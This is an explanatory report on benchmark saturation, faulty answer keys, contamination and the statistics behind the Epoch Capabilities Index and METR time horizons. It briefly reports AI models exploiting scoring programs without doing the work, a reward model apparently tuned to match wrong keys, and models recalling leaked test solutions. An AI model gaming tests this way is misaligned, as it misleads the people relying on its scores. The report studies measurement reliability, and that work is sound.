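LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, counts as highly saturated on the default index, yet the difference between its first and fifth models is significant on an ordinary statistical test. Some discount for the number of items is reasonable, because overlapping items carry less information than the same number of independent ones. But Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root as a compromise to keep test size from dominating, and did not derive it from a measurement of overlap.

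The study checked how much this matters by counting every item. The benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% stayed in the same category. Most moved to a neighbouring category, although three of the five in the table moved by two or three categories. The study is therefore good evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but weaker evidence that nearly half of them are saturated.

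The ordinary test can also be too lenient. Its threshold of 1.96 assumes that someone picked the two models before seeing the scores, but a leaderboard reader picks the first and fifth because of their scores. If five models were equally able and their errors were independent, the best and worst would still differ by more than 1.96 standard errors about 29% of the time. Correcting for this raises the threshold to about 2.7, which LiveCodeBench's gap only just exceeds. A one-point gap between 98% and 97% would need about 3,600 items to reach it.

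### What predicts saturation

When Akhtar and colleagues considered all the benchmarks' properties together, age and test size were the most consistent predictors. The effect of size is partly built into the index, because quadrupling the number of items doubles m, which lowers the index even if every score stays the same. Longer tests do separate models better, but the regression is not independent evidence of that.

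Older benchmarks were only modestly more likely to be saturated (55% of those more than five years old, compared with 43% of those less than two years old), and the trend was not statistically significant by itself. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that scores move closer together because developers repeatedly optimise their models against the same fixed tests. But researchers also wrote the older benchmarks for weaker models, so ordinary progress could produce the same pattern, and the data cannot separate the two explanations.

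Several features expected to protect benchmarks from saturation made no clear difference. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as those with multiple-choice answers. Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated until Akhtar and colleagues accounted for their being 16 months younger on average. However, benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

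Surprisingly, the study found that keeping test data private did not help prevent saturation, but only four of its 60 benchmarks were private. If private benchmarks saturate at the overall rate of 48%, there is about a 7% chance that none of the four would be saturated. Even that result would have missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, so the study had almost no chance of detecting a benefit.

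Artificial Analysis has continued to move towards private tests. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its index as saturated and gave held-out tests more weight "to prevent gaming". In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a version that bases 60% of the index on private questions or withheld answers. These changes are compatible with Akhtar and colleagues' findings. Withholding answers makes them harder to memorise, but models can still get better at the task or type of question until they all score near the ceiling.

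### Comparing models item by item

The calculations so far use only each model's total score. A tester who has the individual answers can compare the models more precisely by looking only at the items that one model passes and the other fails, since items that both pass or both fail give no information about which is more able. If two models score 98% and 97% on 1,000 items, they fail 20 and 30 items respectively, and the strength of the evidence that the first is more able depends on how many of those failures they share.

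| Failures in common | Items only the better model passes | Items only the other model passes | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 1.8 |
| 15 | 15 | 5 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 3.2 |

The same one-point lead could easily be luck in the first row but is very unlikely to be luck in the last. Strong models often fail the same items, because some items are hard for all of them and others have wrong answer keys, so comparing models item by item usually helps show whether a lead is real. This comparison is impossible when a developer publishes only total scores.

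This comparison allows for chance in the selection of items. Models may also answer the same item differently between runs, so testers repeat runs to average out this variation. Repeating runs does not reduce the error from having few items, and many of the harder new benchmarks are short. On the October version of Artificial Analysis' index, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. Half of the index comes from four tests that, according to Artificial Analysis, have between 40 and 132 tasks each. If scores on those four are near 50%, the selection of tasks could give each model's index a standard error of up to 1.5 points, and the difference between two models a standard error of up to 2.1. The error in the difference would be smaller if the two models tend to fail the same tasks. Without each model's results on individual tasks, a one-point lead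 on this index is weak evidence that the first model is better.

### Wrong answer keys and false ceilings

A statistically significant difference in scores does not show which model is better if the answer key is wrong. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues looked for faulty items in fifteen benchmarks that other researchers considered saturated.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave each benchmark question to several leading models and checked by hand every question that at least one model missed. They corrected wrong answers and removed questions that were ambiguous or contradictory. One question was how many bags of cookies someone with 14 bags has, and the answer key gave 2. They call the revised versions "platinum" benchmarks, on which a perfect score should be possible.

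About 5% of the checked items in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were faulty, and leading models were scoring about 95% on it. On most of the fifteen benchmarks, faulty items accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures. The models also made real mistakes, and on most of the cleaned benchmarks no model had a perfect score. Several models, asked which of two events came second, named the first more than 85% of the time. The faulty items had hidden these mistakes, because a developer who saw a score in the mid-nineties could assume that the remaining failures were all due to faulty items and that the model had nothing left to learn.

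On GSM8K and three other benchmarks, the share of faulty items was larger than the share of items that leading models failed, so the models must have received credit on some faulty items. Some of the faulty questions were only ambiguous, and a model could have chosen the intended reading. But a model can also match a wrong answer key because it saw the answer in training.

Wrong answer keys can therefore reverse a ranking. Suppose 30 of 1,000 items have wrong keys. A model that answers every item correctly scores 97%. Another model makes 20 real mistakes on the other items but has memorised the 30 wrong answers, so it scores 98%. The less able model leads by a point, and running the same benchmark again would not correct the order.

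In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) developed a way to find items whose answer keys may be wrong, using the models' answers alone. They collected the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks test whether a model can pick the better of several responses, and three test factual or mathematical knowledge. Land and Bikel fitted the four-parameter IRT formula to each item twice, first assuming that very able models always match the key and then assuming that they never do. When the second version fits better, stronger models disagree with the key more often than weaker ones, so the key may be wrong.

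The method flagged 874 items. Of the 200 most suspicious, excluding those that were matters of taste, 95% had wrong labels. Some errors came from mechanical rules, such as crediting any response that followed a formatting instruction. In one item, the answer key ranked a response claiming that women are expected to lead business meetings in Japan above one with sound advice on etiquette. Other errors came from older benchmarks whose answers nobody had rechecked. Some items had no single best answer.

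Faults were very unevenly distributed. The method flagged 32% of the items in one subset of RM-Bench, a test of models that judge responses, but under 1% of a multiple-choice version of GSM8K. The GSM8K figure is far below the 5% that Vendrow and colleagues found, probably in part because they also counted badly written questions and because answer options can make an ambiguous question answerable.

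The method's main weakness is that it relies on the strong models being right. If they share a misconception that weaker models lack, the method will flag a correct answer key as wrong, so Land and Bikel recommend using it to decide which items people should review. They measured its accuracy against labels that GPT-5.4 assigned after weighing several strong models' judgments, and those judgments could contain the same misconceptions. This risk is greatest on very hard benchmarks, where few people can check the answers.

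Land and Bikel also looked for models that agreed with the wrong keys. One reward model, a type of model that scores other models' responses, matched 78% of the flagged keys, compared with 38% for similar models. It also ranked high on one of the benchmarks. Its developers may have trained it on overlapping data or tuned it to the benchmark. Land and Bikel could not tell which, but in either case its leaderboard score probably overstates its ability.

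Correcting a benchmark's faults does not always change the ranking much. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in August that improvements to its graders had raised scores slightly and left the order of models largely unchanged.

### The faults of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified had both grading errors and leaked answers. OpenAI published it in August 2024 as a cleaned version of an earlier programming benchmark. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on it.

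OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49, the tests required details that the instructions did not specify, such as a function's name. In 26, the tests checked for features that were not in the instructions. The remaining seven had other faults.

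The 59.4% does not apply to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI had deliberately selected ones that o3 found difficult. But 82 impossible problems alone would lower the ceiling to about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so a model without inside knowledge had only about three points left to gain, rather than the roughly 19 that a ceiling of 100% would suggest.

Some models had prior knowledge of the problems or their solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI's reviewers had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", which the instructions did not mention. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the reference solution or exact wording for some problems, and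 Google's model did so when given only a problem's identification number.

Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the 6.0 points by which the best score had risen in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Leaked answers could therefore explain the whole rise, but they may explain less of it, because earlier models may have solved some of the 31 as well. OpenAI concluded that further gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark was in a model's training data. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, until its later audit found faults in that benchmark too.

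### Training on the test and tuning to its format

Training on test material, which researchers call contamination, can produce a statistically real score difference between equally able models. Suppose two such models would fail the same 40 of a benchmark's 1,000 items if neither had seen any of them. If one has memorised the answers to a random quarter of the benchmark, it will pass about 10 of those 40 and score about 97%, against 96% for the other. In the item-by-item test, the gap is 3.2 standard errors, which is strong evidence of a difference even though memorisation accounts for all of it.

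The same amount of memorising would have added 12.5 points to a score of 50%, where the increase would be easier to notice. Contamination raises scores less near the ceiling, but the gaps between models there are so small that even a slight increase can change the order. The ranking may survive if every model was trained on the same material, because all the scores rise, but it is at risk when training data differ. Developers seldom publish enough about their data for outsiders to check whether they do.

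Contamination can happen by accident, because developers train models on huge collections of public text, which often include benchmarks and discussions of their solutions. Akhtar and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples.

Developers can also raise a score by training on many questions similar to those in the test, without using the test questions themselves. The model then learns patterns that raise its score in that format, such as the kinds of wrong options test writers tend to use or the answer length the grader prefers. Akhtar and colleagues cite work in which models learned to choose the right option on some multiple-choice benchmarks without using the question. Keeping test questions private offers little protection against this, because a model tuned to the format will have the same advantage on new questions written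 in the same way.

Testers can partly separate these causes by changing the test. If a model's lead disappears on fresh questions of the same type, the model had probably memorised some of the old ones. If the lead remains on fresh questions but disappears when the same problems are put in another format, tuning is the more likely cause. A lead that remains after both changes is much better evidence of ability. For these comparisons to work, the new questions must be as hard as the old ones and numerous enough to detect a small gap.

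### Humanity's Last Exam and its replacement

Testers have mostly responded to saturation by writing harder questions. For one such test, Humanity's Last Exam, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected questions from experts in many fields. The paper that they and the exam's contributors published in *Nature* in 2026, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, gives the reason for the test: models were scoring above 90% on popular benchmarks such as MMLU. Scale AI reported at the test's launch in early 2025 that models answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly. The best score on the full set in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) was 8%.

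By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools. The exam's makers had also produced HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions that they cleaned and refined with help from researchers. Half the questions test reasoning and half test knowledge. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the original exam with HLE-Diamond, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it.

A rise from 8% to around 70% in less than two years is far too large to be noise, and no plausible number of wrong answer keys could account for it. A small difference, such as that between 68% and 74.2%, is less reliable because the two scores come from different questions and different rules. Artificial Analysis allows no tools on HLE-Diamond, and it warns against comparing HLE-Diamond with its earlier results, which covered only questions without images. HLE-Diamond has 272 questions with images, and a model that cannot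 read images must answer them from the text alone, which could lower its score by up to 27 points.

Cleaning the questions makes HLE-Diamond's ceiling more trustworthy but does not make the test more precise. For two models that score about 68%, a difference of about four points is significant if their failures are unrelated. A smaller difference is enough if they fail many of the same questions.

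Removing easy questions from a benchmark widens the gaps between models' scores without adding evidence that the models differ. For its October index, Artificial Analysis used only 40 of the 70 difficult science problems in the second version of CritPt, leaving out the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts when that version came out. Suppose one model solves 50 of the 70 problems and another solves 46, and both solve the 30 easy ones. On the full set they score 71.4% and 65.7%, a gap of about six points. On the remaining 40 they score 50% and 40%, so the same four problems now make a gap of ten points.

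### When saturation means mastery

Two models may also have nearly equal scores because both have mastered the task. Akhtar and colleagues consider saturation a problem only when the test can no longer detect differences that still exist. The 30 CritPt problems that Artificial Analysis left out may be an example of mastery, since seven models solved all of them five times in a row. A buyer who needs only that kind of work has little reason to pay for the model at the top of the leaderboard.

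To show that a model has mastered a task, a benchmark needs an accurate answer key, so that testers cannot dismiss the remaining failures as errors in the test. It also needs enough varied questions to reveal rare failures. The platinum benchmarks meet the first requirement better than the second. Most contain between 100 and 275 questions, and a model with a perfect score on a set of that size could still have a failure rate of 1% to 3%.

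More recent results suggest that leading models have not mastered some simple tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts, but 80.5% to 92.4% when they had to succeed on repeated attempts and on close variants of the same question. Visual perception questions accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a model that has nearly mastered simple text questions may still be unreliable when similar questions depend on a picture.

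## Combined scales: the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons

When testers replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one, they can separate the leading models again, but they can't compare the new scores with the old ones. Epoch AI and METR have each built a scale that extends beyond the range of any single benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR's time horizon describes a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured in the time a skilled person needs. If either scale had equal units, people could use it to measure the gap between two leading models.

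### How the index joins benchmarks

Epoch AI built the index because benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, which is too soon to follow a long trend. It gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. It then assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

This is the two-parameter formula from item response theory, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single items, with the slope in place of discrimination. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code, and ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4.

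| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The slope also determines how many ECI points a small gap near the ceiling represents. A rise from 97% to 98% corresponds to 5.2 ECI points on a benchmark with WeirdML's slope and 2.0 on one with ARC-AGI's slope. A rise from 50% to 51% corresponds to 0.5 and 0.2 points, respectively.

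A one-point gain on one benchmark does not raise a model's index score by that much, because Epoch AI allows for noise in every score. It initially assumes that a score near 50% typically differs from the predicted value by about 10 percentage points, then adjusts this figure for each benchmark. At 98%, the corresponding error is 2.8 points, which is larger than the one-point gain. Under the initial assumption, a score near 98% carries only about a fifth as much information about capability as a score near 50% on an equally steep benchmark. As models approach the ceiling of one benchmark, their results on harder ones therefore count for more in their index scores, and Epoch AI doesn't have to remove the old benchmark.

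### How overlap carries the scale upward

Models don't all take the same benchmarks, so Epoch AI works out how difficult the benchmarks are relative to one another from models that took several of them. Suppose three models have these scores:

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 5% |
| Y | 95% | 50% |
| Z | 99.7% | 95% |

If both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, Y is 29 ECI points above X, and Z is 29 points above Y. The easy benchmark hardly separates Y from Z, so Z's position depends mostly on the hard one. If Z had no score on the easy benchmark, Epoch AI could still place it about 59 points above X, because X and Y have scores on both.

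Through the same links, an error in one model's score can affect another model's estimate. If Y had seen some of the hard benchmark's answers and scored 60% instead of 50%, that benchmark would look easier than it is. Z's estimated capability could then fall by up to 4 points, even though Z's own results had not changed. Epoch AI warns that values may shift slightly as it adds new results, even for models whose own data stay the same.

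The index uses much less data than a human ability test does. Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 benchmarks. Gregory Lewis's *General capability* (August 2026) reports about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and the typical model has results on only a minority of the benchmarks. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, so a model can't enter the index on near-ceiling results alone.

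One number can summarise a model only if benchmarks rank models in broadly the same order. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 (0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between categories). That is high enough to make a general scale useful, but two models with the same index value can still have different strengths. Epoch AI describes a model whose mathematics results fit an ECI of 160 but whose overall ECI is 155.

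Epoch AI sets the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it gives every other model a 90% interval relative to those two. GPT-5 scored 2.7 under an earlier convention, so the ratio between two models' scores doesn't show how many times more capable one is than the other.

### From human timings to a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025 to give scores a unit that people already understand. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, which starts with self-contained tasks that a program can score automatically, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The task set METR used until autumn 2026 had 228 tasks.

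METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. They generally receive the same instructions as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. For example, if two people succeed in one hour and four hours, the length is two hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR typically had about four attempts per task. For 29% of the tasks, it had no valid timing and used an expert's estimate.

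The AI model attempts each task six times. METR's staff check suspicious successes, in case the model has exploited the scoring program without doing the work. They then fit a curve in which the log-odds of success fall by a constant amount, β, each time the task's length doubles:

log-odds of success = β × log₂(h / t)

Here t is the time a person needs and h is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the model's chance of success is even. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve crosses 80%. If a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and β is 0.7, the curve looks like this:

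| Length of task for a person | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 2 hours | 67% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 33% |
| 16 hours | 20% |

This model's 80% horizon is one hour. A second model with the same 50% horizon but a β of 0.5 would have an 80% horizon of only about 35 minutes. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

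A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length tends to succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks lasting between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across the whole dataset, Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated attempts at a task all had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

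### When the tasks ran out

The time horizon has no maximum in principle, but METR's tasks have a maximum length. In February 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains that the interval was so wide because METR had only 19 tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. The figures for how long such tasks take people were also more often guesses than measurements.

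To find where the curve crosses 50%, METR needs tasks on both sides of that point. It had plenty of short tasks that Opus 4.6 usually solved, which gave a fairly firm lower limit, but few long enough that the model usually failed. As a result, the upper limit is more than 12 times the lower one, or about 3.6 doublings. If horizons double every four months, that is more than a year of progress.

Claude Opus 4.5, the predecessor to Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon of about five hours, just below the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval. If we treat that estimate as exact, the newer model was probably better, but its horizon could have been anywhere from barely longer to 13 times as long. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

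METR published new measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update included open-ended tasks that require judgment and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Citing the news outlet The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

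The new figure is hard to compare with the old one. If horizons had doubled every 3.6 months from 12 hours in February, they would have reached almost 70 hours by late November, well above the 40 or so hours in a working week. The 12-hour estimate may have been too high, or Opus 4.6 may have been ahead of the trend. The new tasks may also be harder for AI than older tasks of the same length. The two measurements don't contradict each other, because the same calculation gives about 30 hours if it starts from 5.3 hours, the bottom of the February interval. But the difference between 12 hours and a working week isn't a reliable measure of how much the best models improved.

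### Whether a doubling always means the same thing

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of a task's length adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption using METR's 228 tasks and the results of 26 models. They replaced the straight line between length and difficulty with a flexible curve, the same for all models, that could rise steeply in some places and slowly in others.

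The resulting curve was close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Tasks that take a person half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. A small gain in ability can therefore raise a model's horizon from about 2 minutes to 30, which is almost four doublings. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

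To check that the flexible curve wasn't fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian predicted results on families of tasks left out of the fit. Both versions of the curve did better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of those models' new horizons fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. The flat region barely changes the estimates for today's strongest models, which were almost the same with the straight line and the flexible curves.

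It could matter for them later, because longer tasks may bring new flat or steep regions, as Nguyen and Fithian point out. Cotra gives a reason to expect a flat one. A one-hour debugging task is hard to divide because each step depends on the last, but a project that takes a person several months can often be split into pieces of a few weeks or less that a team works on in parallel. If AI agents can divide projects like this, a model that manages 80-hour tasks might need to improve only a little to manage much longer ones, and its horizon would rise sharply. Cotra doubts this would work completely, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it.

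Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into time. The rescaled abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the horizons from Nguyen and Fithian's improved curve did. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of general ability on its tasks than of the time people need for them. The estimates are still useful for comparing models, but the hours on the axis call for more caution.

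METR's original fit gives each model its own value of β, so a model's horizon can fall when it succeeds on more tasks. According to Lewis, changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its 50% horizon by about 25%. The extra successes make the curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. Giving all models the same β largely prevents this, because one model's results have little effect on a slope fitted to 26 models. In Nguyen and Fithian's tests, a shared β also predicted results better than separate values did on 11 of the 12 measures.

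### Errors in the human timings

The other weak point is the estimate of how long each task takes humans. METR treats this time as exactly known, although it may come from a few people or from a guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with this uncertainty included.

| Change to the analysis | Effect |
|---|---|
| Include uncertainty in the human times | Intervals for horizons widen by 14% |
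| Count failed human attempts | Horizons rise by 28% to 47% |
| Shift all times by the typical spread between people | Horizons rise or fall by a factor of 2.3 |
| Any of the variations tried | Doubling time changes by less than 10% |

Counting failures raises the horizons. People who fail a task would often have needed longer than those who succeed, so counting only the successes makes tasks look shorter than they are.

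The doubling time is stable because it doesn't change when all task lengths are wrong by the same factor. If every task really takes twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles, but the doubling time and the ratio between two models' horizons stay the same. An error that grows with the length of the task would change both. For example, ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have assigned more skilled people to the harder tasks, which would make the long tasks look too short. METR's public data cannot rule this out.

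A task's measured length depends on who is timed, even when the timing is accurate. Lewis cites METR's finding that its own engineers were about ten times as fast as hired contractors on tasks from maintaining METR's code. If METR had timed its own staff on those tasks, a ten-hour task would have counted as a one-hour task, even though the AI's work would have been the same.

### The dispute over equal intervals

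Lewis argues that neither scale is an interval scale of AI capability. In METR's data, he finds that each additional six percentage points of raw score goes with about one doubling of the time horizon. Suppose a model that completes 40% of the tasks has a horizon of one hour. Its successors would then look like this:

| Tasks completed | 50% horizon | Gain in score | Gain in horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
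| 40% | 1 hour | | |
| 46% | 2 hours | 6 points | 1 hour |
| 52% | 4 hours | 6 points | 2 hours |
| 58% | 8 hours | 6 points | 4 hours |
| 64% | 16 hours | 6 points | 8 hours |

The same results show steady progress when plotted as scores and exponential progress when plotted as time horizons. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) resembles the plot of scores. When Epoch AI launched it, a gain of 5 ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

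METR's defenders can answer that it measured the human times separately, so the exponential growth is a finding about AI rather than a result of the formula. Lewis replies that the growth may instead reflect how people respond to difficulty. The time a person needs tends to grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them, and psychologists have found patterns of this kind in everything from reaction times to online tests. A child might need weeks to work out a problem that a mathematics student solves in an hour, but few people would call the student hundreds of times as able.

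Lewis also considers what follows if each hour of time horizon counts as an equal unit of capability. The horizon rose from 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. That gain of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon, so one new version would add more capability than all previous progress in AI. On the 80% horizon, the same step was only about 40% as large as everything before it. Most people would find the first conclusion absurd, but Lewis concedes that intuition may be a poor guide and that time may be the right measure of capability. For a company that wants to replace hours of paid work, the value of a longer horizon could rise in proportion to its length, whatever it implies about ability.

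The index avoids this problem but relies on Epoch AI's assumption that all benchmarks follow the same S-shaped logistic curve, differing only in position and steepness. On any given benchmark, a rise from 50% to 73% then represents about as much added capability as a rise from 88% to 95%. Lewis notes that real benchmarks follow the curve only approximately and that other curves can fit the data equally well. If Epoch AI allowed each benchmark its own curve shape, the data would establish only how the models rank.

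He considers the choice of curve a minor issue for long trends. It matters more for small gaps near the ceiling, because the curve determines how large a rise from 50% counts as equal to a rise from 97% to 98%.

| Assumed curve | Equivalent rise from 50% |
|---|---|
| Logistic | to 60% |
| Based on the normal distribution | to 57% |
| Asymmetric, approaching 100% quickly | to 54% |
| Asymmetric, approaching 100% slowly | to 63% |

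The same one-point gap corresponds to 4 to 13 points in the middle of the scale, depending on the curve. Scores near the ceiling are too noisy to determine which curve is right.

Even with a perfect fit, equal steps on such a scale would only be equal changes in the log-odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, as Lewis explains. A model's skill at answering mathematics questions may not rise in proportion to its skill at mathematics.

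### Did both scales speed up in 2024?

Agreement between the index and the time horizon does not necessarily confirm that both measure capability evenly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on both in 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models improved about two to three times as fast as other models. Progress also sped up on a combined mathematics scale, but not on WeirdML.

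Neither scale's calculations build in this change. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fits the index's formula without any information about time or computing power, and METR's fit doesn't use release dates either. But Lewis suggests that the choice of tests may have affected both. Researchers published many new reasoning benchmarks in 2024, and in the index these have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. METR's suite also shifts partway up from very short software actions to longer tasks, which probably separate models more sharply. When steadily improving models reach tests that separate them more sharply, their measured progress can speed up.

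Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive. WeirdML's shallow slope fits his explanation, but Epoch AI suggests that developers may not have trained reasoning models for WeirdML's conditions, which allow only five attempts and no external tools. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models. It cautions that the three scales on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically, so progress elsewhere may have been slower.

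### How Epoch AI and METR read their own scales

Epoch AI says that the index is linear, so a 10-point gain should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. It also says that a value means nothing by itself and that other things people care about need not rise in proportion to it. Lewis accepts these caveats but disagrees that equal gains are equally impressive. Nobody can settle that disagreement with data, because there is no independent measure of impressiveness. But researchers can test whether ECI points predict a particular outcome, such as how often people accept a model's work.

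Epoch AI also sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, train for particular benchmarks more aggressively than other developers. If so, the index understates the lead of the best closed models over open ones.

According to METR's guidance, a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long a model can work alone. AI agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. The comparison is with a capable newcomer, such as a freelance contractor, rather than an employee who already knows the project. An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that AI can do any job that fills a working day, because METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and results that are harder to judge. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary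 by several orders of magnitude.

METR treats the trend as exponential because an exponential fitted its data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line did. Lewis disputes the inference from exponentially longer tasks to exponentially greater capability, not the fit itself, and METR's own warnings give some support to that distinction.

### Which comparisons hold up

Models that are far apart stay in the same order under nearly every change in method. Raw scores on METR's tasks, the abilities that Nguyen and Fithian estimated and METR's own horizons all rank such models almost identically. Lewis found a correlation of about 0.97 between models' ECI values and their ranks, so the ranking alone would show most of what a chart of the index shows.

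The order of neighbouring models near the top is less secure. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names those two models as the highest on the index in November 2026. If one is better at programming and the other at science, Epoch AI could change their order by adding several hard programming benchmarks, even if neither model changed. Epoch AI also publishes separate scores for programming and mathematics, so readers can partly guard against this by checking whether the same model leads on both.

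The size of a gap between two models is meaningful only under certain conditions. The ratio between two time horizons stays the same if METR's human times are all wrong by the same factor, but it can mislead if the models lie on either side of a flat region or beyond the longest well-timed tasks. Gaps in ECI points can be compared with each other only if the logistic curve is right, and the choice of curve matters most near the ceiling. The safety official can therefore use these scales to learn whether model A or model B is probably more capable, but not to work out how much more dangerous it is.

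## Reliability over many steps: when a small difference becomes a large one

We can calculate how a small difference in error rates affects long tasks even without an interval scale of ability. If any mistake ruins the result, a model that makes half as many mistakes can complete tasks about twice as long. One point near a benchmark's ceiling may be half of a model's remaining errors, so a gap that looks trivial on a leaderboard could matter a great deal, depending on how errors behave in real tasks.

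### How errors compound

Suppose a model completes each step of a task correctly with probability p, the steps are independent, and the model can't undo a mistake. It then completes two steps with probability p × p and n steps with probability pⁿ. It succeeds half the time when pⁿ = 0.5, which gives a task length of n = ln(0.5) / ln(p) steps.

| Success per step | Success over 100 steps | Length at which success is 50% |
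|---|---|---|
| 97% | 5% | 23 steps |
| 98% | 13% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |

When the per-step success rate p is close to 1, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so a tenfold cut in errors makes that length ten times as long. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point per step, but it makes a 100-step task likely to succeed instead of likely to fail. A full point in the middle of the scale, from 50% to 51%, lengthens the task by only 3%.

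*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that benchmarks of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. If a model's accuracy rises from 98% to 99% to 99.5% in successive years, the gains in accuracy shrink, but the length of task it can complete doubles each year.

### A half-life for AI agents

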